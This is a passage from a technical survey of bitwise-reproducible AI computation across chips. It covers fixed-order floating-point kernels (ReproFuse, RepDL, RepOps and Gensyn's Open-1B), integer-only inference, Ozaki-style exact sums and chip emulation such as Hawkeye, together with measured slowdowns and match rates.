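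The main drawback is that the chip can't use its floating-point matrix units, because their rounding differs between chips and software can't change it. The chip has to use its ordinary arithmetic units instead, which are much slower. Cooper and colleagues list a peak of 51 trillion FP32 operations per second for the H100's ordinary units. Donaghy and colleagues give a figure of 1,000 trillion operations per second for the matrix units of a slightly different version of the chip. The slowdown is smaller when a model generates text for a few users, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

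### ReproFuse

ReproFuse applies this idea to a language model's linear layers, the matrix multiplications that use the model's weights. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 inside the kernel, just before multiplying. LayerCast reads an FP32 copy instead, so it moves about twice as much data.

The design has four rules:

1. The kernel uses only standard FP32 fused multiply-adds.
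2. Nobody tunes the kernel on the local chip. The shapes of the matrices determine its settings, and these are the same on every GPU.
3. When a kernel splits a long sum across cores, the number of pieces depends only on the length of the sum. One core adds up each piece from start to finish, and a second kernel then adds the subtotals in a fixed order.
4. For batches of up to 64 requests, the settings don't depend on the batch size.

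The first rule is easy to break by accident. ReproFuse is written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. On recent Nvidia GPUs, Triton by default runs FP32 multiplications on the matrix units in the shortened TF32 format. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, has a setting that turns TF32 off, but it doesn't affect Triton kernels. When TF32 was turned off in PyTorch but not in the kernel itself, all nine test multiplications gave exactly the TF32 results.

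Cooper and colleagues then dropped the rules one at a time and measured the effect of each on the A100, L40S and H100.

| Rule | Result without the rule | Cost of keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard operations only | With TF32, none of 9 multiplications matched on all three GPUs | Typically 2.4 times slower than TF32 when generating text and 5.6 times when reading a prompt |
| No local tuning | 7 of 9 multiplications matched | Typically 1.4 percent more time, at worst 22 percent for shapes that the models use |
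| Fixed split of long sums | With atomic additions, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 cases | None; the fixed order was typically 4 percent faster |
| No dependence on batch size | Results changed with the batch size in 14 of 18 cases | Up to 25 percent more time for batches of 16 or fewer |

A common rule for keeping all the cores busy split the sums in one multiplication into 2 pieces on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. Most other settings affected only speed. The 72 candidate settings for generating text included four ways of splitting the sum, and they produced only four distinct outputs. However, Cooper and colleagues warn that one version of Triton behaves this way and nothing guarantees it, so fixing all the settings is safer.

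The main test used seven multiplications, covering text generation and prompt reading, BF16 and FP32 weights, and some awkward sizes. A CPU generated the inputs so every GPU received the same bits. All seven outputs were bitwise identical across the three GPUs, whereas none were identical with Nvidia's library.

Whole models came close to the same result. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set, all three GPUs generated identical text. In the twelfth, one token out of 381,426 differed. The top token led by 0.0000038 nats on the A100 and L40S, but the top two tied exactly on the H100, and the software chose the one with the lower token number. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the first layer's attention kernel, which they had not fixed. Its output differed by about 0.00000006 on the H100, and later layers amplified the error. The final answer was the same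 on all three GPUs.

That result is excellent for comparing text, but far from enough for a verifier who compares hashes of the logits. The gap between the top two logits was bitwise identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4 percent of positions. That share fell to 9.6 percent when one of the GPUs was the H100, because attention, normalization and sampling still used kernels that varied with the chip.

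The batch rule holds only up to 64 rows. Above that, ReproFuse switches to its settings for reading prompts, and the bits change. A verifier who feeds a finished answer through the model in one pass would usually exceed 64 rows, while the prover, who generated the answer one token at a time, may not have. The verifier would therefore have to repeat the prover's computation with the same batch shapes, or both would need kernels that group the additions the same way above and below 64 rows.

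ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, which also avoids the matrix units. Avoiding these units changes how chips compare in speed. The L40S has a higher peak speed than the H100 in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, and it matched or beat the H100 on four of the five multiplications in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and 32 requests at a time.

All of this evidence comes from Nvidia chips. In principle the argument applies to any chip with a correct fused multiply-add, but Cooper and colleagues call bitwise portability between vendors "an open problem", because the software differs as well as the hardware.

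### Correct rounding

Attention needs exponentials, whose results the standard does not fully specify, so fixing the order of operations is not enough. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents an open-source library from Microsoft Research that deals with this through correct rounding. The function must return the exact value rounded once by the standard rule.

For example, e¹ is 2.71828…, which lies between the neighboring BF16 numbers 2.703125 and 2.71875. The second is closer, so it is the correctly rounded result. Both are within one ULP of the exact value, so two libraries that guarantee only an error below one ULP could return different results. Correct rounding allows only one result for each input, so vendors can use different algorithms, tables or circuits and their results will still match.

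Correct rounding is difficult when the exact value lies almost halfway between two representable numbers, because an approximation with a tiny error can round to the wrong one. The library then has to compute extra digits until the answer is clear. This is manageable in FP32 because a function of one number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. *RepDL* uses existing correctly rounded libraries or algorithms that work at higher precision.

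A long sum has no such standard definition of the right answer, so *RepDL* fixes the order of its additions. By default, it adds the terms one after another, which keeps a chip busy as long as there are more sums than cores. One layer of the image model ResNet-50 needs 802,816 separate sums for a single image, and an A100 has 6,912 cores to compute them. A language model generating one token may have only a few thousand sums in a layer, which is why ReproFuse splits each sum. For such cases, *RepDL* offers a second order, which adds terms in pairs and has a different function name to prevent confusion.

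It treats formulas the same way. Batch normalization, which rescales the numbers in a layer, is usually defined as

(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) · w + b

A program can divide x − μ by √(σ² + ε) and then multiply by w, or it can compute w / √(σ² + ε) once and multiply x − μ by the result. The two methods are equal in ordinary algebra but can round differently, so *RepDL* treats them as separate functions.

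The library supports only FP32. It turns off compiler options that rearrange arithmetic but lets the compiler merge multiplications and additions, and two compilers could choose different ones to merge. The *RepDL* paper calls the slowdown mild but gives no measurements, and it reports no tests across vendors.

### RepOps

Gensyn, the company that trained Open-1B, took the same approach in a library called RepOps. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Verde* and credit *RepDL* as the first open-source library of this kind that they know of. Gensyn wanted a client to be able to hire several computing providers without trusting any of them. Disputes work much as in Srivastava and colleagues' audits, except that the referee traces a disagreement to a single operation inside a training step. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources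 needed to run the model. This procedure works only if honest providers always get the same bits, whatever hardware they use.

The Open-1B version of RepOps covers Nvidia GPUs, x86 and ARM CPUs, and Apple chips. Where these chips differ, it adopts the behavior of the least capable one. For example, Apple GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, while Nvidia GPUs and CPUs keep them by default. Apple GPUs can't easily be made to keep subnormals, but the other chips can replace them with zero, so RepOps replaces them on every chip.

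Some of the differences that Gensyn had to remove are easy to miss. Training involves many averages, which require dividing by the number of items. On a CPU, PyTorch does a correctly rounded division, as IEEE 754 specifies. On an Nvidia GPU, it multiplies by the reciprocal instead, which can change the last bit unless the divisor is a power of two. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, for example, 3 ÷ 3 is 1, but 3 × 0.333 is 0.999. RepOps always multiplies by the reciprocal.

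RepOps can use either separate multiplications and additions or fused multiply-adds, as long as every chip does the same. Gensyn used separate operations for Open-1B. Its later inference software uses fused multiply-adds, according to its documentation.

### Replaying one step of Open-1B

Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in just under a month, using 48 H100 GPUs in six servers. Anyone who wants to check a training step on one machine has to reproduce the work of all 48 GPUs, including which text each one received and how they combined their results.

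Ordinary training software often distributes text in a different order when the number of GPUs changes. For Open-1B, the training seed and the list of data files determine one long stream of text, which the software cuts into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R, so the contents of each window don't depend on the number of GPUs. A counter-based random number generator supplies the initial weights, so they don't depend on the hardware either.

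During most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches per step and added up the resulting gradients, the numbers used to correct the weights. A single machine replays this by doing the first GPU's six batches, then the second GPU's, and so on. It adds the results of the eight GPUs in a server in order and takes their average. It then combines the averages from the six servers in the same pattern as the original cluster:

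((s₁ + s₂) + (s₃ + s₄)) + (s₅ + s₆)

The cluster could not use Nvidia's communication library for these sums, because the order in which the library adds numbers depends on how the GPUs are connected. When a single device recomputed one of the library's sums, the results agreed to about eleven decimal places but not in every bit. Within each server, Gensyn instead had the GPUs send each other the unsummed numbers and add them locally in a fixed order. On six servers, Gensyn's replacement for the sum between servers took 3.5 times as long as Nvidia's version.

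A step in the main part of the run took about 28 seconds on the cluster. At the same speed per GPU, one H100 would need about 22 minutes for a step and more than three and a half years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore proposes that many people each check a few steps. It published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so anyone checking a step in between presumably has to replay the steps since the previous checkpoint.

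### The cost

Donaghy and colleagues measured training speed in ordinary PyTorch and in RepOps, using the same model and data, without hashing. The INT8 version, which they used for the actual run, does most of its matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers. These multiplications can use the matrix units without losing reproducibility.

| Servers, with 8 H100s each | Ordinary PyTorch in BF16 (tokens per second) | RepOps in BF16 | RepOps in INT8 |
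|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 42,100 (6.8 times) |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 (11.4 times) | 82,700 (6.5 times) |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 (10.1 times) | 159,700 (5.8 times) |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 (8.8 times) | 217,500 (5.2 times) |

The BF16 column is the better guide to how much a fixed sequence of floating-point operations slows computation. On one server, ordinary PyTorch reached 40.5 percent of the GPUs' theoretical speed and RepOps reached 3.3 percent. The gap narrows with more servers, mostly because ordinary PyTorch is fast enough that this cluster's slow network limits it. With hashing, the INT8 version was 6.7 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on six servers.

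Arun and colleagues earlier reported much smaller slowdowns, but they used FP32 on both sides of the comparison, so their figures leave out most of the speed that a developer would normally gain from BF16 and the matrix units. On an A100, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters took 58 percent longer to run and 67 percent longer to train with RepOps, and an 8-billion-parameter model took 98 percent longer to run. The slowdown also varied a lot with the hardware. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, training the 1-billion-parameter model took 374 percent longer.

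The overhead also affected the finished model. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and cites the overhead as one reason. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, against 61.5 for OLMo.

A twelvefold slowdown may be tolerable for a verifier who reruns a small sample of work. But the prover has to use the same slow kernels in the original run of everything that might be checked later, so a state that agreed to this would give up most of its chips' speed all the time. Even so, this adds far less computation than a cryptographic proof, which would convince a verifier without a rerun. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model.

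### Gensyn's software for running other models

Gensyn also offers a Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) for running existing open models. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe it as a package that runs a model and produces a receipt containing hashes of the prompt, settings and output, along with the exact version of the model. Another person can then rerun the job on different hardware and compare the result with the receipt.

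According to Gensyn's documentation for version 0.8.0, REE can run models with up to 72 billion parameters. It can place successive layers on different GPUs without changing the output. It can also adjust how it divides a matrix among cores to suit each chip, since this doesn't affect the order of additions within each sum. It uses correctly rounded exponentials and sines.

The receipt covers the output tokens but not the logits, so a successful check is weaker evidence of bitwise reproducibility than it may seem. The check would often succeed with LayerCast as well.

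Any agreement has to specify the version of REE, because updates can change its results. Version 0.6.0 changed the bits produced by one normalization kernel, version 0.7.0 changed how some kernels treat subnormals, and version 0.8.0 changed attention on Nvidia GPUs for texts longer than 256 tokens. Each change can make older receipts fail even if the original run was done honestly, and Gensyn advises people to check a receipt with the version that produced it. According to the notes for recent versions, more operations on Apple chips now match ordinary processors byte for byte, which suggests that coverage there was incomplete in earlier versions.

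### How strong is the evidence?

Open-1B is the most complete attempt to make a neural network reproducible across vendors, because it covers every operation in training on four kinds of hardware. However, Donaghy and colleagues list the supported hardware without giving replay results for each chip. They report training in seven segments and comparing hashes for the overlapping steps whenever they resumed from a checkpoint. This supports determinism on their own cluster but doesn't show that an Apple laptop would get the same hashes.

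Gensyn has released the model, data, training code and audit software, so outsiders can test this themselves. But RepOps is proprietary, and parts of REE come from Gensyn's servers under its own license. No independent audit of RepOps or Open-1B appears to have been published. A security review listed as Trail of Bits' *Gensyn Delphi Dynamic Paramutuel Markets* (2026) covers Gensyn's prediction-market software.

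A hobbyist who gets the published hash on different hardware can be fairly confident in the result. A government would want more assurance, since software it can't inspect could return the expected hash without computing it. The safest solution would be for each side to write its own kernels from a shared specification, which correct rounding and a fixed order of operations make possible. If two independently written programs gave the same hash on two vendors' chips, neither side would have to trust the other's code.

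### AMD, Ascend and TPU chips

ReproFuse, *RepDL* and RepOps have no reported results on AMD GPUs, Huawei's Ascend or Google's TPUs. The method should also work on these chips if their ordinary arithmetic follows IEEE 754 and their compilers preserve the agreed sequence of operations.

The case for extending this approach to AMD chips is fairly strong. In Zahid and colleagues' FP32 tests without compiler optimization, 99.7 percent of the comparisons between AMD and Nvidia matched. This suggests that the basic arithmetic agrees, although the tests didn't include a fixed-sequence model. Triton also supports AMD GPUs, so porting ReproFuse might not require a complete rewrite.

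Reproducibility might slow AMD GPUs less than Nvidia GPUs. If AMD's FP32 matrix instructions are indeed chains of standard fused multiply-adds, an AMD GPU could match an Nvidia GPU's results while still using its matrix unit. Both GPUs would have to use fused operations, as in ReproFuse, because the matrix unit could not be used for the separate multiplications and additions in Open-1B.

Less is certain about Ascend and TPU chips. Their vector units would have to do the multiplications instead of their matrix units. Someone would need to check how the vector units round, whether they keep subnormals and whether they have a true fused multiply-add. The least-capable-chip rule can deal with some differences, for example by banning fused operations or subnormals on every chip. It can't easily deal with a chip that rounds additions differently, because every other chip would have to reproduce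 that rounding in software, which would take much more computation.

The compiler may be the harder problem on TPUs, since the extra precision that caused Anthropic's 2025 bug would also be enough to change a hash. Developers would have to turn off every compiler option that allows extra precision and inspect the compiled program, much as Cooper and colleagues had to discover that Triton was using TF32.

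The slowdown could also be worse on these chips. It depends on how fast the ordinary units are compared with the matrix unit, so a chip designed mainly around its matrix unit could slow down the most.

A first test could use Cooper and colleagues' method, which needs only a fixed set of inputs, one kernel for each chip and a comparison of the outputs. If seven multiplications matched on an H100 and an Ascend, that would not prove that a whole model can match, but a single mismatch would show which assumption had failed.

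## Using whole-number arithmetic

A program that must follow a fixed sequence of floating-point operations can't use a chip's matrix units, because each vendor's units round differently. Whole-number arithmetic makes these units usable again because adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order. If a model's matrix multiplications contain only whole numbers, Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and Google matrix units must all return the same bits, provided that each computes the true sum.

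Developers convert a model to whole-number arithmetic by quantizing it. They store each number as a whole-number code, and many codes share one scale factor. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the weight 0.37 becomes 37. The usual format is INT8, whose codes run from −128 to 127. Many schemes leave out −128 to keep the range symmetric.

### How long a sum can be

INT8 matrix units normally add their products in a 32-bit integer accumulator, which holds numbers up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger total overflows. The largest product of two symmetric codes is 127 × 127 = 16,129, so a sum of n products is safe if

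16,129 × n ≤ 2,147,483,647

This allows up to 133,144 terms. The limit holds for any order of addition, because no partial sum can exceed the total of all the magnitudes. If the codes include −128, the largest product is 16,384 and the limit drops to 131,071 terms, which matches the condition in *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026).

Sums in language models usually stay far below these limits. The longest sum in the forward pass of Open-1B's quantized layers has 5,632 terms. 16-bit codes would be much harder to use, because a 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of only two of their largest products.

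Overflow does not always break reproducibility. When a total is too large, many integer circuits wrap around to the lowest number they can hold and continue counting from there. Wraparound addition gives the same result in every order, so two chips would get the same wrong number. Some circuits clip the total to the highest number they can hold, so the result can depend on the order of addition.

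### Exact sums in floating-point units

Floating-point matrix units can also add whole numbers exactly, as long as every partial sum stays below 2²⁴ (16,777,216). Below that limit, the FP16 and BF16 units with published descriptions keep enough bits to represent the ones place, so they never round, and their hidden order of addition doesn't affect the result.

Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *AWE*, give the general condition. If the inputs from the two matrices are no larger than c_A and c_B, a single FP32 accumulator is exact for sums of up to K terms, where

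K = 2²⁴ / (c_A × c_B), rounded down

For codes up to 127, this gives 1,040 terms. Smaller codes allow much longer sums.

| Largest codes in the two matrices | Terms in a 32-bit integer accumulator | Terms in an FP32 accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| 127 and 127 | 133,144 | 1,040 |
| 127 and 7 | 2,415,617 | 18,872 |
| 7 and 7 | 43,826,196 | 342,392 |

A kernel can split longer sums into blocks. For a sum of 4,096 terms, it would sum four blocks of 1,024 terms separately, convert each total to an integer, and add the integers. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs (the second row), most layers would need no splitting.

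These limits come from the number formats and published circuit descriptions, not from a test across vendors. They also fail on units that keep fewer bits. The H100's FP8 unit keeps only 13, so its totals would have to stay below 2¹⁴, or 16,384. E4M3 FP8 can represent every whole number only up to 16, but the sum of 63 products of 16 × 16 is already close to 16,384. A kernel that assumed the FP32 limit on such a unit could give different results on different chips without any warning. Huawei's Cube unit and Google's MXU would need testing before a kernel relied on that limit.

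### The Ozaki scheme

The Ozaki scheme uses exact sums like these to get high-precision results from low-precision matrix units. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes it as splitting one matrix multiplication into several, each of which the chip can compute without rounding errors.

A decimal example shows the idea. To multiply 4,725 by 3,816 with a circuit that takes only two-digit numbers, split them into 47 and 25, and 38 and 16. The four small products are 1,786, 752, 950 and 400. Shifting each to its proper place and adding them gives

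17,860,000 + 75,200 + 95,000 + 400 = 18,030,600

which is exact. For matrices, the chip computes a whole matrix multiplication for each pair of slices. The original version of the scheme drops the smallest products, so L slices take L(L+1)/2 multiplications. An INT8 slice holds about 7 bits, so FP64's 53-bit significands need eight slices and 36 multiplications.

A newer version works with remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 11 identify any whole number from 0 to 76. The chip does one exact multiplication per divisor and then reconstructs the full result. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* that Nvidia built Ozaki-style emulation into its matrix library in October 2025.

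This suggests a way for two vendors' chips to agree on floating-point results without changing the model. *SGEMM-cube* points out that enough slices make it possible to round the exact product correctly. Two chips that did this would get the same bits even if they sliced the numbers differently. If they drop small products to save time, however, they have to drop the same ones and add the rest in the same order. The amount of computation grows with the range of the inputs, and there seem to be no published tests across vendors.

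The method that *SGEMM-cube* presents for Huawei's 910A would not work for this purpose because it aims for FP32-like accuracy, not identical bits. It computes only three of the four products of its slices, and rounding errors can occur in the sums within those products.

### Steps between the matrix multiplications

A matrix multiplication produces large whole numbers, which have to become small codes again before the next one. An integer-only program does this with a multiplier m and a shift of k bits, chosen so that m/2ᵏ is close to the desired scale factor:

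new code = round(c × m / 2ᵏ)

For a scale of 0.003 and a shift k of 16 bits, the multiplier m is 197. A total of 10,000 then becomes 10,000 × 197 / 65,536, or about 30.06, which rounds to 30. Both sides need the same m, k and rule for ties.

The other steps need their own definitions. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes an engine called tritify that runs models without floating-point arithmetic.

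| Step | Integer definition |
|---|---|
| Softmax (turning attention scores into weights) | Subtract the highest score, then look up each exponential in a table |
| Normalization | Add the squares exactly, then find the inverse square root with an integer algorithm |
| Activation function | Look up the result in a table |
| Position encoding | Multiply by sines and cosines stored in advance as scaled whole numbers |
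| Choice of experts (the parts of some models that process each token) | Compare whole-number scores and break ties by the expert's number |

These approximations can be very accurate. Karim's table for one common activation function was off by at most 0.00005, and the inverse square root was off by less than one part in a billion. A function of a single 8-bit code needs only a 256-entry table. The two parties should share the finished table instead of each computing its own.

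Hardware designers can specify a whole neural network in this way. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes an INT8 chip whose specification fixes every rounding rule, accumulator width and table convention. A software model of the chip predicts its output byte for byte.

Gensyn's Open-1B combines integer and floating-point arithmetic. The linear layers inside the model's blocks and one of the two multiplications in attention use INT8. The other attention multiplication, softmax and normalization use floating point with a fixed order of operations. Training sums one set of attention gradients in 64-bit fixed point, which is integer arithmetic with an implied scale, so the order of those additions doesn't affect the result, as with the INT8 operations.

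### Integer language models on different processors

Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using whole-number arithmetic on an Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor, which have different instruction sets (ARM and x86). Both chips produced the same hash of the logits for a 512-token text. The model's top choice matched the floating-point model's at 509 of the 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties.

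In a larger test, three machines jointly ran GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters. When prompted for the capital of France, they produced the same seven-token answer as a single machine, with the same hash at each of the 46 layers. The run took more than ten minutes, and Karim does not claim a speed advantage over ordinary floating-point software.

A reproducible result can still be wrong. An earlier version of the engine used 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵ for a small constant in the normalization step of another model, OLMoE. With the wrong constant, the engine chose the same experts as the original model only 45.5 percent of the time. After the correction, it did so in 508 of 512 cases. Both versions gave repeatable hashes, so two parties who compare only hashes could agree on the output of a badly converted model.

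Batching can still change the results. The engine sets one scale factor for a whole tensor from the largest number in it, so an unusually large value for one token changes the rounding for all the others. Processing a text in a single pass therefore gave different bits from processing it one token at a time, although the top choices stayed the same. This would be a problem for a verifier who uses teacher forcing. A fixed scale, or a separate one for each token, would solve it.

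Karim's paper has little GPU evidence of its own, only a single matrix multiplication that gave the same bits on an Apple GPU and a CPU. But Karim also reports on Barry's detllm, which runs all of Qwen3-0.6B in integers. It produced the same hash on two generations of Nvidia GPU and on AMD, Intel and Apple CPUs, and its results did not depend on batching. Integer arithmetic can also make training reproducible. *int-llm*, by nmicic, offers a tiny integer-only language model that anyone can retrain, in about two seconds on a desktop or ten minutes on an early Raspberry Pi, and compare with the published file byte for byte.

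None of these projects reports results on an AMD GPU, an Ascend or a TPU, but encryption research provides indirect evidence for the Ascend. *AscendFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs neural networks on encrypted data using the INT8 mode of the Ascend 910B3's Cube unit. It splits 32-bit numbers into bytes, multiplies the bytes on the Cube unit, adds the products in 32 bits, and reconstructs the exact result. A wrong bit in this kind of encryption can turn the decrypted answer into noise, so the Cube unit's INT8 sums are probably exact. *AscendFHE* builds on similar byte-splitting methods for GPUs and TPUs.

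### Where INT8 agreement breaks down

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) tested image classifiers on Raspberry Pi computers with several generations of ARM processors. With a small classifier in FP32, switching between two software backends on the same chip changed the output for all 1,000 test images. In INT8, the outputs were identical across both backends and all four devices.

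When the researchers quantized only the input image, the first layer's outputs matched across backends but the next calculation layer's did not. Quantizing before every calculation layer removed all the differences.

Two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, each produced identical outputs on two generations of chip for all 500 images tested. On a subset of 50 images, all the intermediate tensors also matched, including the raw 32-bit sums. The newer chip has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to a 32-bit total, while the older one needs a longer series of instructions.

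The exception they identify is an instruction on x86 processors called PMADDUBSW. It adds two products and clips the result to 16 bits, so no sum can exceed 32,767. Suppose the four products to be added are 18,000, 18,900, 0 and 0:

- If the instruction pairs the first two, their sum of 36,900 becomes 32,767, and so does the total.
- If it pairs each large product with a zero, nothing is clipped and the total is 36,900.

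Kernels that pair the numbers differently can therefore give different results even though they use only integers. Newer x86 processors avoid the problem with VNNI instructions, which add directly into 32 bits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra base this explanation on Intel's documentation and did not test x86 machines. It also can't account for the differences Schlögl and colleagues found between x86 processors, because those tests used FP32. An agreement to use INT8 should still require full-width sums with no intermediate clipping.

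### Learned image compression

Some compression methods use a neural network to estimate the probability of each piece of an image, so that likely pieces take fewer bits. The decoder runs the same network and needs exactly the same probabilities to interpret the file. If one probability differs, the decoder may misread a piece and then use it to predict the next ones.

*Towards Reproducible Learning-based Compression* (Pang, Lodhi and colleagues, 2024) shows an H100 failing to decode a 3D scan that an A100 had compressed. A single-bit difference can crash the decoder. The paper cites earlier work by Ballé and colleagues that solved the problem for one type of compression model by using integer networks.

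Their own solution keeps the floating-point network. The encoder rounds each probability coarsely and adds flags to the file for values near a rounding boundary, much like the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues. The method also needs a limit on how far two chips can differ. With a rounding step of 0.004, the flags made the files 1.7 to 2.8 percent larger when the method allowed for errors of up to one millionth, and 9 to 15 percent larger when it allowed for errors ten times as large. An integer network needs neither the flags nor the error limit, but developers have to build the model with integer arithmetic or convert it.

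### Loss of quality and the work of conversion

A model loses some accuracy when it uses only 8 bits per number. In the ARM study, moving from FP32 to INT8 changed the predicted label for 8.0 percent of images with MobileNetV2 and 6.8 percent with ResNet50V2. The changes were the same on both chips, so the number format caused them, not the hardware.

Karim's engine follows the original model more closely because its weights have about 19 bits. But these weights don't fit into an INT8 matrix unit. Each would need three 8-bit slices, and multiplying every pair of slices would take nine matrix multiplications instead of one. In return, the conversion needs no retraining or sample data.

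Training in INT8 from the start is harder. Donaghy and colleagues also trained the same architecture in BF16, and after 400 billion tokens Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the BF16 model's, so it gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on average. For scale, Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by 0.2 nats between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. The two runs also used different software, but quantization is the most likely cause of a gap this large.

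The training needed several repairs before it worked. At first, the model learned its scale factors along with its weights, but some of the factors drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights. Gensyn fixed this by recalculating the factors from the weights at every step, which added about 2 percent to the training time. Another fault left some attention gradients at zero and made the others rise slowly, an increase that became visible after about 116 billion tokens.

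For inference, a state may be able to avoid most of these problems by converting a finished model to whole-number arithmetic. But as with slow kernels, the original runs would have to use the converted model too, so any loss of quality would affect ordinary users.

### INT8 speed on current chips

INT8 has been a fast format for years. You et al. list 590 trillion INT8 operations per second for the Ascend 910B3 and 1,513 trillion for the PCIe version of the H100, each twice the chip's FP16 speed. AMD's specifications for the MI300X and Google's for the TPU v6e also put INT8 at twice the speed of BF16, though both companies have since released newer chips.

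Nvidia is now moving away from whole-number arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the B300 gained speed in 4-bit arithmetic by giving up speed in INT8 and FP64. According to Hayashi and colleagues, the B300's newest tensor core instructions have no INT8 version, although the B200's do. For the newer Rubin GPU, Nvidia gives preliminary figures of 250 trillion operations per second in INT8, 4,000 trillion in BF16 and 17,500 trillion in FP8. By that INT8 figure, Rubin is about one sixth as fast as the H100 in INT8.

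New Nvidia chips could still use whole-number arithmetic by computing the same sums on another circuit. BF16 represents every whole number up to 256, so a Rubin GPU could store INT8 codes as BF16 numbers and add them in blocks of up to 1,040. Its BF16 units are 16 times as fast as its INT8 units, so this method should still be faster even with the extra work of combining blocks. The sums would be exact if Rubin's BF16 unit keeps as many bits as Blackwell's, but that would need to be tested.

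Hayashi and colleagues build INT8 multiplication from 4-bit numbers. Doubling the values of the FP4 format gives 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12, which are enough to write any whole number in base 13 if digits can be negative. For example, 100 is 8 × 13 − 4. INT8 values need up to three digits, so the direct method takes nine FP4 matrix multiplications. Hayashi's team reduced this to six by giving the digits weights of 1, 29 and 37 instead of powers of 13. Matsuoka puts the B300's FP4 speed at 10,000 trillion operations per second. With six multiplications, its INT8 speed would be at most about 1,700 trillion, slightly more than the H100's, before counting the time needed to split and recombine the numbers.

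The two sides therefore don't need the same circuit or even the same internal number format. A B300 could build its sums from FP4 pieces while an Ascend 910B3 used its INT8 mode, and both should get the same whole numbers.

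## Simulating one vendor's chip on another machine

Fixed sequences of operations and whole-number arithmetic both require the prover to change how it runs its models, which somewhat reduces speed or quality. With emulation, the prover keeps its ordinary fast software, and the verifier predicts every rounding that the prover's chip makes. The verifier can do this on almost any processor, because aligning, truncating and adding bits takes only whole-number operations.

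An A100 and an H100 give different answers when they add four products of 2⁻²⁵ to 1, and a laptop without an Nvidia chip can compute both answers. A program can imitate the A100, which keeps 24 bits after the binary point, by counting in units of 2⁻²⁴. The 1 becomes 16,777,216 units and each product is half a unit, which the program truncates to 0, so the answer is 1. The program can imitate the H100 by counting in units of 2⁻²⁵. The 1 becomes 33,554,432 units and each product becomes 1 unit, so the total is 33,554,436 units, or 1 + 2⁻²³.

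### Seven Nvidia products compared

Emulation needs a chip that gives the same bits every time, and most models met this condition in Cankaya's experiments. In one, seven Nvidia products each ran Qwen2.5-7B in FP16 ten times on the same 1,134-token prompt. Each product gave identical numbers every time. The two A100 versions also matched each other, as did the two H100 versions and the H200. The A40 and the L40S matched no other product.

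The table gives the distance between the models' internal numbers on each pair of chips (the square root of the summed squared differences).

| | A40 | H100 and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 and H200 | | | 0.456 |

The A40 and the A100 both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, but they are further apart than the A100 and the newer L40S. This doesn't fit Cankaya's view that the differences come from boundaries between chip architectures. The A100 and the L40S also follow the same rules for 16-bit matrix multiplication. Their special functions, such as the fast exponential, are probably the same too, since *SFU-Sim* (Xie and Su, 2026) found no difference between an A100 and another chip from the L40S's generation. The most likely remaining cause is the choice of kernels, so an emulator has to model the software as closely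 as the chip.

Cankaya also measured how much a verifier can learn by rerunning work on a different GPU without emulating the original one. For each change of setup, Cankaya divided the difference it caused by the difference that changing the GPU alone caused. When the ratio is near 1, the verifier can't detect the change of setup. Between an A100 and an H100, switching the attention algorithm gave a ratio of 10.5 when the model was reading a prompt, and switching between two 4-bit weight formats gave 26.7. Changing the batch size gave 1.08, and splitting the model over more GPUs gave 0.90. A prover could therefore misreport its batch size undetected to a verifier with a different chip, unless the verifier can predict the original chip's bits exactly.

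### Hawkeye

*Hawkeye* lets an auditor reproduce a chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, using a simulator built from tests of the chip. It requires nothing from the provider. Two of its researchers, Srivastava and Boneh, had earlier worked on the shared rounding log, which does require the provider to store its rounding decisions.

The simulators cover the GPU generations of the A100, L40S and H100, and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. They matched the hardware on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices and on the full-size ones. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the format and the chip being simulated. An H100 at its peak speed would need about a seventh of a millisecond. The code is not optimized for speed, and *Hawkeye* argues that a slow program is tolerable because an auditor has to repeat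 a computation only once.

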